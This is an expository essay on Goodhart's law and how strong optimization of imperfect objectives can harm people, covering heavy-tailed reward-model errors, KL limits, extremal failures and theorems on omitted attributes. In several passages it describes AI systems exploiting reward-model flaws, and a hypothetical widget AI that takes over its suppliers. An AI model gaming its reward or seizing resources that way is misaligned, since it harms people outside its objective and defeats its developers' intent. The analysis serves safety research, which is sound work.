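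In practice the gap would also include ordinary mistakes, such as underestimating what a turbine costs. If the program picks a plant with a large gap of that kind, the company gets less than it expected, but nobody downstream is hurt. The theorems cover both kinds of gap, so they describe harm to people only to the extent that the gap consists of harm.

Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the gap is independent of G. This assumption is incompatible with the premise that harm is independent of the score, unless every option has the same gap. If a plant's damage is unrelated to its *net* value, then a plant with an extra million dollars of damage must, on average, save an extra million dollars. Selecting for savings therefore also selects for damage, and the tails of the distributions determine how strongly.

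If G and the gap are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If the gap is exponentially distributed and G can't exceed 1, G improves for a while and then levels off. Both cases are examples of "weak" Goodhart.

The gap may instead follow a power law, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks like a power of 1/x. If the goal is bounded, the average G then rises at first as selection strengthens, but later falls back to its level without selection. Along the way, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers turns negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call "strong" Goodhart. This happens because an option with a low G needs a huge gap to reach a high score, and a power-law gap that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by a lot. So the options with the lowest G tend to have the highest scores.

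Even when a score looks excellent, how far selection can safely go depends on the distribution of the gap between M and G. If M and G have a correlation of 0.99 over the whole library and both are normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that the score stays useful up to a selection of about one option in 50 billion, or 35 bits. If the gap follows a power law, their rule is to stop at the top 14%, which is less than three bits. In that case, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

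In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a similar pattern in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, because this is cheaper than careful human checking, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes. They then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* writes the reward as U = X + V, where V is the true value and X is the error. The mathematics applies to any score, even though a chatbot trained on human ratings is far from indifferent to people.

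They prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent, X has a sufficiently heavy tail and V's tail is much lighter, then selecting for ever higher scores U eventually brings the average of V back to what it was before selection. A very high score is then almost always due to a very large error. "Catastrophic" therefore means losing the whole benefit of optimization, not ending up with a lower average V than at the start. If X has a tail lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V rises without limit as selection gets stronger.

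In the plant example, though, if G returns to its base average while the savings M keep growing, the damage must be growing as fast as the savings. The plant's average dollar value to everyone together is no worse than a random plant's, but the company gets all the savings and the people on the river suffer all the damage.

### Limiting bits on average

Developers often try to prevent such problems by penalizing the trained system for departing from the original. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become, averaged over the new system's outputs. If a program picks at random from the top fraction q of the old distribution, the KL divergence is exactly log₂(1/q) bits. So capping KL divergence seems to cap optimization power.

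A limit on KL divergence constrains the average score much less when scores have heavy tails. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, so that scores above 1,000 turn up once in a billion tries. Then change the system so that they turn up once in a thousand tries, keeping relative probabilities the same among the scores above 1,000 and among those below. The average score doubles from about 1.5 to about 3, but the KL divergence from the original system is only about 0.02 bits. The same rise in the average takes even less divergence if it comes from still higher scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score there are systems with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

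The proof relies only on the score being heavy-tailed, so it applies equally to harm. If harm is heavy-tailed, a system with a tiny KL divergence from a safe one can still do enormous harm on average. If harm is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence does limit the average harm, which returns to its ordinary level as the divergence goes to zero.

A quantilizer avoids this weakness because it limits how much likelier every option can become. In the example with scores above 1,000, the altered system made some outcomes a million times likelier, which barely affected the average. A 0.01-quantilizer can't make any outcome more than 100 times likelier.

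Kwa and colleagues show that dangerous systems of this kind exist, but they don't claim that training will find them. They expect that with an ordinary penalty on divergence, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might let true value grow as well. They worry more about schemes that hold divergence at a fixed target, because a system can then raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while its other replies get worse.

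### Models that build in the coupling

The most alarming results assume that the worst options have the most misleading scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the average goal G goes to minus infinity as selection gets stronger. The gap between score and goal averages zero and has the same variance for every value of G, so the score might look equally reliable for good and bad options. But the gap has a thicker tail for lower values of G, so a very high score is most likely to come from an option that is terrible for people. They offer this as a worst case and don't argue that the gap has this shape in real systems.

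In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from results like these that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems show only what follows from assumed distributions, so they don't establish this default. Other assumptions give flat or slowly growing harm.

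The 2025 paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that the gap and the goal are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the gap, the correlation between M and G fades as selection strengthens, but G keeps rising without limit. The paper calls this case "benign". If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the gap and c their covariance, the average G among options scoring above a high cutoff m is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

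The gap makes up the rest of the score, m × (b + c)/(a + b + 2c), so harm can keep growing even in the "benign" case. If c = 0 and the gap's variance is 1% of the goal's, about 1% of every extra dollar of savings is damage. The harm stays flat only if c = −b, which is when the gap and the score are independent. A plant that does more damage must then be worse for people overall by the full amount of the damage, with no saving to offset it.

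The paper's heavy-tailed example is "strong". G is never negative and averages 1 in the base distribution, and options with smaller G tend to have larger gaps. As the cutoff rises, the average G among the selected options falls toward zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the gap has a lighter tail, because the paper links the two quantities so that an option then needs an even smaller G to produce the same large gap. With the simplest settings and a cutoff of 10, the average G is roughly 0.01 if the gap's density falls as the inverse cube of its size, and roughly 0.001 if it falls as the inverse fourth power. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict the harm.

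Strong selection can fail even when the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value V. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V follows a standard bell curve and only mediocre options, those with V between −1 and 1, have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. Under strong selection V ends up at zero, because an average option with a lucky error is much easier to find than an excellent one.

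### Evidence on tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation without directly imposing the link between the score and the gap. In it, a program recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The test used to choose the program underestimates this drift but is otherwise correct. Over 100,000 candidate programs, the test score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the candidate with the best test score achieved only 986 on the true goal, less than 2% of the highest value among the candidates, 56,539. They caution that one simplified simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems. Still, it shows that a single wrong number in a test can produce a heavy tail, and that choosing the best of 100,000 candidates, about 17 bits of selection, can be enough to find it.

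Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot replies, and most of the results looked like a bell curve, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. If a chatbot gave the best string from this search 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 19 bits and the average reward would rise by only about 0.03. Ordinary selection raises reward far more at the same KL divergence. These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, although the researchers couldn't search every possible string.

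Kwa and colleagues note that earlier experiments found that true quality declined when developers optimized too hard against small reward models, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, since replies that exploit flaws in the reward model also tend to be bad replies. They also point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so maximizing profit may be riskier than maximizing a reward model's ratings.

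A small test may not reveal which case applies. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, both the goal and the gap follow power laws, and the gap has the thicker tail. The average value of the goal rises until selection reaches about 22 bits, or one option in four million, and then falls. A company that searched a library of a million designs would see only improvement, and could reasonably conclude that a larger search would do even better.

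Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, but the C/q limit can mark out a safe region short of it without any knowledge of tails. A company willing to accept 100 times the ordinary harm, C, can apply up to about 6.6 bits of selection, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100. It would still have to know C, including the contribution of designs so rare that none of its engineers has ever examined one.

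## Extremal Goodhart: when past experience stops applying

So far the plant program has chosen from a fixed library of existing designs. A more capable program could also propose plants that no engineer has drawn, and the record of ordinary plants may be a poor guide to those. This creates a risk of extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails at very high scores, in conditions unlike those where people checked it. With an indifferent optimizer, the proxy that fails may be the developers' rule of thumb, learned from moderate scores, that high-scoring designs do little harm.

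### Height and basketball

Garrabrant distinguished extremal Goodhart from three other failures in a 2017 post, and Manheim and Garrabrant later formally defined all four. Suppose a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. Height helps, but some tall people are clumsy, so the team will play a little worse than its height suggests. In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when the coach puts the players in high heels, which makes them taller but worse at basketball. In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the measure for their own ends, as when players who know the rule lie about their height.

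Extremal Goodhart appears when the coach finds Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. Wadlow had a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. Height predicts skill across the heights that coaches normally see, but not at 2.72 metres.

Extremal Goodhart can happen without anyone cheating. An optimizer that knows nothing about people can run into it as easily as one that knows a great deal about them, so keeping models of humans out of a system protects against it much less than against manipulation.

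Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the remedies in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. The standard statistical fix for regressional errors is to mark down high scores by the amount luck usually contributes. In principle the same fix works for extremal Goodhart, but only if somebody can put sensible probabilities on conditions nobody has seen. The coach, for example, would need to know how a height of 2.72 metres affects the human body.

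*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and doubts that Goodhart's original law was about anything like the regressional effect. Neither objection concerns the extremal category, which matters most of the four for accidents.

### A rule that holds only in the middle

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a familiar relationship can fail at extremes. In the first, model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people have fitted a simplified version of it to a narrow range. Suppose warming a river by w degrees does w + w⁴ units of damage to its fish. At a tenth of a degree, the w⁴ term adds only a thousandth to the total, so a biologist would reasonably report that damage is proportional to warming. At ten degrees, that estimate is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

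The second is a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. In their notation, the goal G equals M + x when the measure M is at or below a threshold a, and M + y when M is above it. One of their examples is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Even perfect measurements from below that boundary could mislead anyone who used them above it.

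The power plant can cross such a boundary. Suppose the engineers, out of habit, gave every plant in the library a cooling tower that sends 98% of the waste heat into the air, so each plant warms the river by only about a twentieth of a degree. The differences in cost come from turbines, pipes and buildings, so data on all million designs would show no correlation between cost and river temperature. Even the strongest possible search of this library would find a plant that barely warms the river.

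Then the company lets the program draw its own designs. The cheapest one has no cooling tower. It sends the whole river through the plant, because that much cold water allows smaller heat exchangers. This leaves the riverbed dry between the intake and the outlet, and in a drought the water below the outlet gets warm enough to kill the fish. The threshold a here is the cost of the cheapest plant with a tower. Above that threshold, cost is unrelated to river temperature, but every cheaper design heats the river.

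This differs from tail dependence because the library contained no towerless plants. If it had included them, this would be tail dependence, and someone with the full data could have calculated the danger in advance. Data from ordinary plants give no basis for that calculation, and more of the same data would make the statistician more confident without adding any information about towerless plants.

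Physical limits can also end a reassuring trend. Suppose savings and river health, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, rise together across ordinary plants with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that no plant can lie outside a circle of radius 5, so savings² + health² is at most 25. Plants with savings of 3 have an average health of 1.5, and at savings of 4 the average is about 1.8. But at savings of 4.9, health can't exceed 1, and the cheapest possible plant, with savings of 5, has a health of exactly 0, which is average. A boundary of another shape could leave the river in any condition, and data from ordinary plants wouldn't show the shape because those plants lie too far from the boundary.

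### Why mild search gives no warning

Turning up the search gradually and watching for trouble may not catch such failures, as a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A chatbot can give three replies to a prompt. Two of them each turn up 49% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third turns up 2% of the time, with a quality of 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common replies correctly, so it looks useful, but it gives the rare bad reply the highest score.

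On these numbers, a developer who draws one reply gets an average quality of 0.74. Drawing four and keeping the one with the highest reward raises this to 0.84, and the developer keeps the bad reply only 8% of the time. With 20 draws the average falls to 0.73, and with 100 draws it is 0.47. Someone who stopped testing at four draws (two bits of selection) would have seen steady improvement.

A patient tester would find the bad reply because it was already on the list, but no amount of mild search will find an extreme that lies outside the list. Demski and Garrabrant write that extremal Goodhart often arrives "with little or no warning", and compare it to estimating a value beyond known points rather than between them. They also suggest a rough order in which the failures appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a company could fix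 the earlier failures and reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had Goodhart's law under control.

### What reach adds

Whether an optimizer can reach options outside ordinary practice matters more here than how many bits of optimization it applies. The C/q limit on harm applies only to options that ordinary practice would produce at least occasionally. If no engineer would ever have drawn a certain plant, its probability in the base distribution is zero, and the limit doesn't cover it. A quantilizer is safe because it would never choose that plant, but for the same reason it can't come up with anything really new.

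Even a program with little freedom can choose designs that no one has experience with. Suppose a plant has 30 parts and the program can choose among ten versions of each. That allows 10³⁰ different plants. If engineers had built a million of them and watched each one for decades, they would have experience with one combination in 10²⁴.

Each part of a dangerous plant's design may have worked well elsewhere. Coastal power stations often have no cooling towers because the sea can absorb their heat, and dams regularly send whole rivers through tunnels. A program that models only pumps, pipes and prices has no information that would mark a plant combining these features as more unusual than either feature alone.

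Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large space of options will find some that themselves carry out adversarial strategies. A program that only chooses pump sizes won't find any, but one that also writes the plant's control software might select software that pursues a goal of its own. That software could work around people's defences even though it was produced by accident.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, link the danger from AI to a combination of properties rather than to capability alone. These properties include working across many domains, using external tools, carrying out long sequences of actions and being in use in many places at once, and most of them increase how much a system can affect. They add that no property establishes a catastrophe by itself, and that each step from a first failure to a disaster needs its own argument.

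### A gas that people chose because it did nothing

Refrigerant design is a real case of a useful rule that reversed at the extreme. Early household refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a nontoxic, nonflammable replacement with a suitable boiling point. They chose a chlorofluorocarbon, which guinea pigs breathed without harm. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it.

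Among the gases people already used, less reactive ones were safer. Chlorofluorocarbons were so unreactive that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere could break them down. The most common one lasts about a century, long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits it and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of the ozone molecules that shield people and crops from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%.

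The chemical stability that made the gas safe in a kitchen also let it reach the ozone layer. Chemists later found substitutes by moving away from extreme stability. Adding a hydrogen atom to the molecule produces a gas that mostly breaks down before it gets that high. One such gas lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere and does roughly a twentieth as much ozone damage per kilogram.

The case fits the argument about indifferent optimizers only in part. Midgley's team cared about people, since they tested for poisoning, and their search was weak by the standards of a computer. But the product's reach grew over the next forty years, as factories came to make hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. The case is therefore evidence that an extreme can hurt people without hostility or great intelligence, even when the designers have looked for the harms they know about.

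Chlorofluorocarbons are also evidence that side-effect harms can stay bounded. They were safer than the gases they replaced, and they probably prevented many deaths in kitchens. After their damage to the ozone layer came to light, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. The harm stayed limited because the damage was slow, chemists understood it in time, and factories could switch to substitutes.

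### Optimal plans with nothing to spare

The chlorofluorocarbon story is a single case that people remember because it went wrong. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard test library. Linear programming finds the best plan when the objective and the limits are all weighted sums, for example the cheapest blend of crude oils that meets a fuel standard. They used commercial software to find the optimal plan for each problem, then randomly changed the uncertain numbers by up to 0.01% and checked whether the plans still satisfied the limits.

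In a later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that the optimal plan broke at least one limit by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 problems. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst, a problem known as PILOT4.

One limit in PILOT4, which requires a certain total to be at least 23.4, shows how this can happen. In the optimal plan, one term contributes about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, so the plan meets the limit exactly. A 0.1% error in the subtracted terms can amount to 105, more than four times the required total. When the researchers added random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan broke the limit half the time and fell short by more than 150% in 18% of trials.

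The best plan in a linear program lies at a corner of the permitted region, where several limits hold with no slack. An ordinary plan in the interior has slack in every limit, so it can absorb small errors that nobody considered. Because slack costs money, a strong search removes it. A plan that satisfies the limits on paper usually works in practice, but the best plan on paper may not, which is extremal Goodhart applied to feasibility.

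Small disturbances did even more damage in their engineering examples. They designed an antenna from 40 rings so that it would send little signal in unwanted directions. With no errors in the ring settings, the strongest unwanted signal was 0.018, against a main beam of about 1. With errors of 0.1%, it rose to between 97 and 536. They also computed the stiffest arm that could be built from thin bars for a particular load. When a different load pushed on it with a hundredth of the force, the arm gave way 17 times as much as it did under the load it was designed for.

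Engineers would object that nobody builds such things. They make the bars of a bridge thicker than the calculation requires, often by 30 to 50%, to allow for errors in the calculation. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski agree that protection is possible, and they found that it sacrifices very little performance. Requiring the plans to survive errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1% in any of the NETLIB problems. An arm designed to withstand small stray loads was only about 0.2% less stiff under the main load.

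But the protection worked only because the researchers in each case listed the numbers that might be wrong and the limits that had to hold anyway. A safety margin in the thickness of a pipe does nothing for a river that none of the limits cover. Many of the limits broken in the NETLIB problems may also have been unrelated to safety, so the 13 failures measure how often optimal plans are fragile, not how often they hurt people.

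### Firebreaks where the sparks usually land

Designs can be very sturdy against the stresses their designers expected and still be fragile to others. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle call this combination "highly optimized tolerance". Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square may hold a tree. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid, and if it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of squares with a living tree afterwards.

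If trees are planted at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they cover about 59% of the squares. Around that point the clumps join into one that spans the forest, and denser planting mostly gives the fire more trees to burn. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle's designed forests reached yields above 90%.

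Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, so the best design puts many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the rule for a smooth version of the model. The best area for a patch of trees is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local probability of a spark. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are 100 times larger. Most fires are small, but fires of at least ten times a given size are only about 30 times rarer than fires of at least that size.

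That is a heavy-tailed distribution, and optimization created it, even though the sparks followed a bell curve. The theorems about heavy tails take the shape of the distribution as given, but in this model maximizing the yield gives a harmless-looking source of accidents a heavy tail.

The designed forest's safety depends on the forester's assumptions. If sparks start landing evenly everywhere, large fires become more common than small ones, because the large patches are where the forester expected few sparks. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets a fire cross into the next patch. Either change has little effect on a random forest, but its fires are far larger on average when sparks land where expected.

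Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in power grids, computer networks and the first Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on the slower Ariane 4. In 1996 the new rocket's sideways speed produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside for it. The guidance system shut down, and the uncrewed rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Engineers had tested the software, but not on the flight path the new rocket would follow.

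Carlson and Doyle stress that their model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system. Newman and colleagues note that large fires are considerably more common in the real world than in the model. They also show that the heavy tail depends on the forester's objective. If the forester weights large losses more than in proportion to their size, the best design has smaller patches, and fires that burn everything disappear. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with strong caution. They warn that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

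This kind of caution protects what the forester counts, which is timber. Suppose a village stands at a corner of the forest where sparks almost never land. The cautious design would help the village somewhat, since every patch is smaller. But neither design would put a firebreak around it, because it has no timber.

### When an extreme reaches people

Many of the extreme states that optimization reaches are harmless. Chess programs passed the human world champion in 1997 and have improved enormously since, reaching positions that no person would have found. Their side effects are still about what they were, a little electricity use and fan noise, because a stronger chess move has no effect outside the board.

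An optimizer that acts on the physical world can also make people safer as a side effect. A power plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity and produces one gigawatt has to shed two gigawatts of waste heat. If fuel is expensive enough, the cheapest design might convert 60% of the heat and shed only about 0.7 gigawatts, which would leave the river cooler. Passenger jets have become both cheaper to run and much less likely to crash since the 1960s, but regulators and customers insisted on safety, so it was always part of the objective.

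Extremal Goodhart produces serious side-effect harm only if the search reaches conditions outside the range anyone has checked and those conditions change something people depend on, such as the water in a river or the ozone layer. A very strange arrangement of pipes inside a sealed building doesn't qualify, because it changes nothing that people outside depend on.

Testing helps most when the damage is quick and close by. It would have caught a refrigerant that poisoned guinea pigs, but it missed the harm from one that took decades to reach the stratosphere. Testing is also weaker when the tests and the search share the same assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether any set of expectations can be trusted to spot problems in proposals optimized to look good by those same expectations. A program that designs plants in a simulator and then checks them in the same simulator will tend to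 pick designs that benefit from the simulator's mistakes, so a separate test with different mistakes provides much better evidence.

There is some reason to expect that extreme conditions will often affect things people care about, at least in the physical environment. People have put their towns, farms and fisheries where present conditions suit them, and most of these tolerate only a modest range of temperature, water and air conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that optimizers tend to push variables their objective leaves out to extreme values, and theorems now give conditions under which this must happen.

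## What happens to conditions the objective omits

Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if a system controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care a great deal about one of those variables. Russell compared the result to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He was replying in November 2014 to "The Myth of AI", a conversation published on Edge.org. One contributor, the psychologist Steven Pinker, had asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to massacre bystanders or take over the world, according to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). Russell's argument doesn't depend on robots wanting to do either.

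### Why the extremes

In the power plant, wide cooling pipes cost more than narrow ones, but water flows through them more easily, so the pumps use less electricity. The cheapest diameter is somewhere in the middle. Sound insulation around the turbine hall also costs money, but the objective has no term for noise, so the program thins the insulation until there is none left.

Optimization drives an omitted variable to an extreme when moving it in one direction keeps improving the score and nothing counteracts this. A variable that doesn't affect the score, such as paint colour, stays where it was. Omitted variables usually affect the score through shared resources, since money, land or water used for one purpose isn't available for another.

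*Edge instantiation*, a short article on the same tendency, gives the example of an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces and so makes each face as small as possible to fit more in. The search for the highest score pushes the AI to this extreme. Picking at random from everything that counts as a smile might have produced something odd, but not reliably tiny faces.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

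Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this observation into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, such as clean water or electricity, and a person prefers more of each. A robot's objective counts only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each one.

A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot moves the world through possible states, and its score approaches the highest score available.

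Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose the process had settled while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed part of the allowance to increase an attribute that counts toward its score. Its score would rise, so the process couldn't have settled there.

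The proof does not depend on what the robot knows about people or how it searches. If the theorem's conditions hold, the argument for bounded harm cannot rely on the premise that selection leaves unscored features alone.

The theorem covers both side effects, such as noise from the uninsulated turbine hall, and instrumental harms, such as taking a town's water. In both cases, the omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

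But reducing an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that their result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". Suppose someone values a tonne of wheat and a tonne of rice equally, however much they already have of either. A robot that converted all the rice fields to wheat would not harm that person.

### Dividing a river

Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between a power plant, an irrigation scheme and the people downstream, who get whatever the other two leave. The true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three shares, so losing a unit reduces the value more when the share is small. The program's objective includes only the first two shares.

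| Plant | Farms | Downstream | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 7.01 | 10.52 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 7.61 | 9.92 |
| 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| 49.95 | 49.95 | 0.1 | 7.82 | 5.52 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 (legal minimum) | 7.38 | 10.37 |

The plant and the farms end up with equal shares because the objective counts both, so taking water from either one lowers the objective. Taking water from downstream does not, because the objective omits that share. If x is the amount left downstream, the people there lose (100 − x)/(2x) points for each point the objective gains. This loss rises from 1 point at the equal split to 4.5 when 10 units are left and about 500 when 0.1 is left, so each further point gained does more harm than the last.

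A legal minimum of 20 units downstream keeps the true value from falling below 10.37, which is close to the best possible, and still leaves 40 units each for the plant and the farms. The program would leave exactly 20 units downstream, so the people there depend on the minimum being set correctly.

In the same example, suppose every division of the water is equally likely in the base distribution, which leaves 33.3 units downstream on average. Among the best-scoring one in 1,000 divisions (about ten bits of selection), the average falls to roughly 0.26 units, and among the best one in a million (about 20 bits), to roughly 0.0026. Each further bit takes about 0.46 points of true value from the people downstream, so harm rises linearly with optimization power, whereas under a joint normal distribution it grew only with the square root.

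A logarithm can fall without limit, but real losses are bounded. Once the river is dry, people move away or die, and a stronger optimizer can't take any more water from them.

### How low the total can go

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimization will eventually push this total value below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the person's preferences meet a compactness condition. Roughly, this condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

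Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition: the more the person has of an attribute, the less a further unit is worth compared with what it uses up. The river example satisfies the condition because its logarithms behave this way, while wheat and rice of constant, equal value don't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete objective while the person keeps returning to at least a fixed level of value.

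The law on the river prevents the program from meeting the requirement that an attribute can fall far enough. To bring the true value below 10, the program must be able to cut the downstream share below about 11 units, but the law sets a minimum of 20.

The river started at its best possible division, so every step made things worse. Real situations usually start with room for improvement, so an incomplete objective can help for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100.

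Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, the total also rises, levels off and then falls, and the system ends up doing net harm whichever two attributes the designers include in the objective.

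### When omitted conditions survive

The proof works only if lowering an omitted attribute frees something the robot can use, but sometimes lowering it reduces the robot's score instead. Suppose the farms need workers who live downstream, so the downstream share affects the program's score with a tenth of the weight of the others. The highest-scoring division then leaves about 4.8 units downstream, and the true value is 9.29. People are much worse off than at the start, but a stronger search does no further damage unless machines replace the workers.

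An objective might also aim for an ordinary amount instead of a maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should make 15 widgets, where conventional methods make 10 and efficient ones make 15. The paper argues that even with this modest target, the AI would gain by controlling its surroundings if deliveries can fail and machines can break. If its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, the average score equals minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance of the average of v from 15. An AI that already makes 15 on average can improve only by reducing the variance, which it might do by building spare factories or taking over its suppliers.

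This incentive is real but small. If output varies with a standard deviation of 3, the AI can gain at most 9 points by removing all variation. Once the standard deviation is down to 0.1, only 0.01 points remain. Even a modest penalty on resource use would stop it well before it took over the supply chain, whereas an AI that maximizes widget output always has more to gain.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises another objection to Russell, arguing that the variables an objective omits are likely to reach extreme values only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which it won't in reality. This has some force, because an optimizer that isn't sure an unfamiliar design will work has a reason to stay with familiar ones.

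A cautious program protects only what its score depends on. Suppose a program manages a plant that needs 30 units of water, and a drought might halve the amount that reaches it. If the program is cautious, it would claim 60 units in advance, leaving less for everyone else. Uncertainty about the people downstream wouldn't make it more careful with them, because what happens to them doesn't affect its score.

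The theorem also assumes that the robot gets as close to the highest score as possible. In the river example, most of the damage comes at the end, when raising the objective from 7.80 to 7.82 lowers the true value by more than 2 points. A program that stopped at 7.61 would leave 10 units downstream. Maier and colleagues argue that real training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, because of limits on what the model can represent, on the data and on the training procedure. Such errors might keep a system away from the extremes, but they might also leave it pursuing something nobody chose, so they aren't a dependable restraint.

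### Objectives that mention everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave out some attributes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues report an objection from the researcher Neth that objectives which respond to every attribute in a simplified way also deserve study. The river program with a small weight on the downstream share has such an objective and does limited damage, but Cross and colleagues show that other such objectives can be catastrophic.

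An objective is catastrophic if optimizing it drives the average value to people down to its lowest possible level as optimization power grows without limit. How accurate an objective must be to rule this out depends on how many states of the world people regard as perfect. If they regard none as perfect, a mistake about a single state is enough to permit a catastrophic objective, but developers can make more mistakes without permitting one if people regard many states as perfect.

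One example is a railway junction with two switches and two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A flawed objective gives the first three settings the same values but scores the crash at 1.0. If an optimizer picks each setting with probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the strength of optimization, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10. With 20 switches, there would be about a million settings to check.

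These results show that a bad objective can pass a strict test, but they don't show that training is likely to find one. The railway objective also gives its top score to a crash, which is closer to a bug than to an objective that ignores crashes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more ordinary mistake, in which the objective rewards the real goal but also gives a small reward for something that helps to reach it. In its simple example, the policy with the best average score stays at the helpful step and neglects the goal.

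### Why skill is more dangerous than clumsiness

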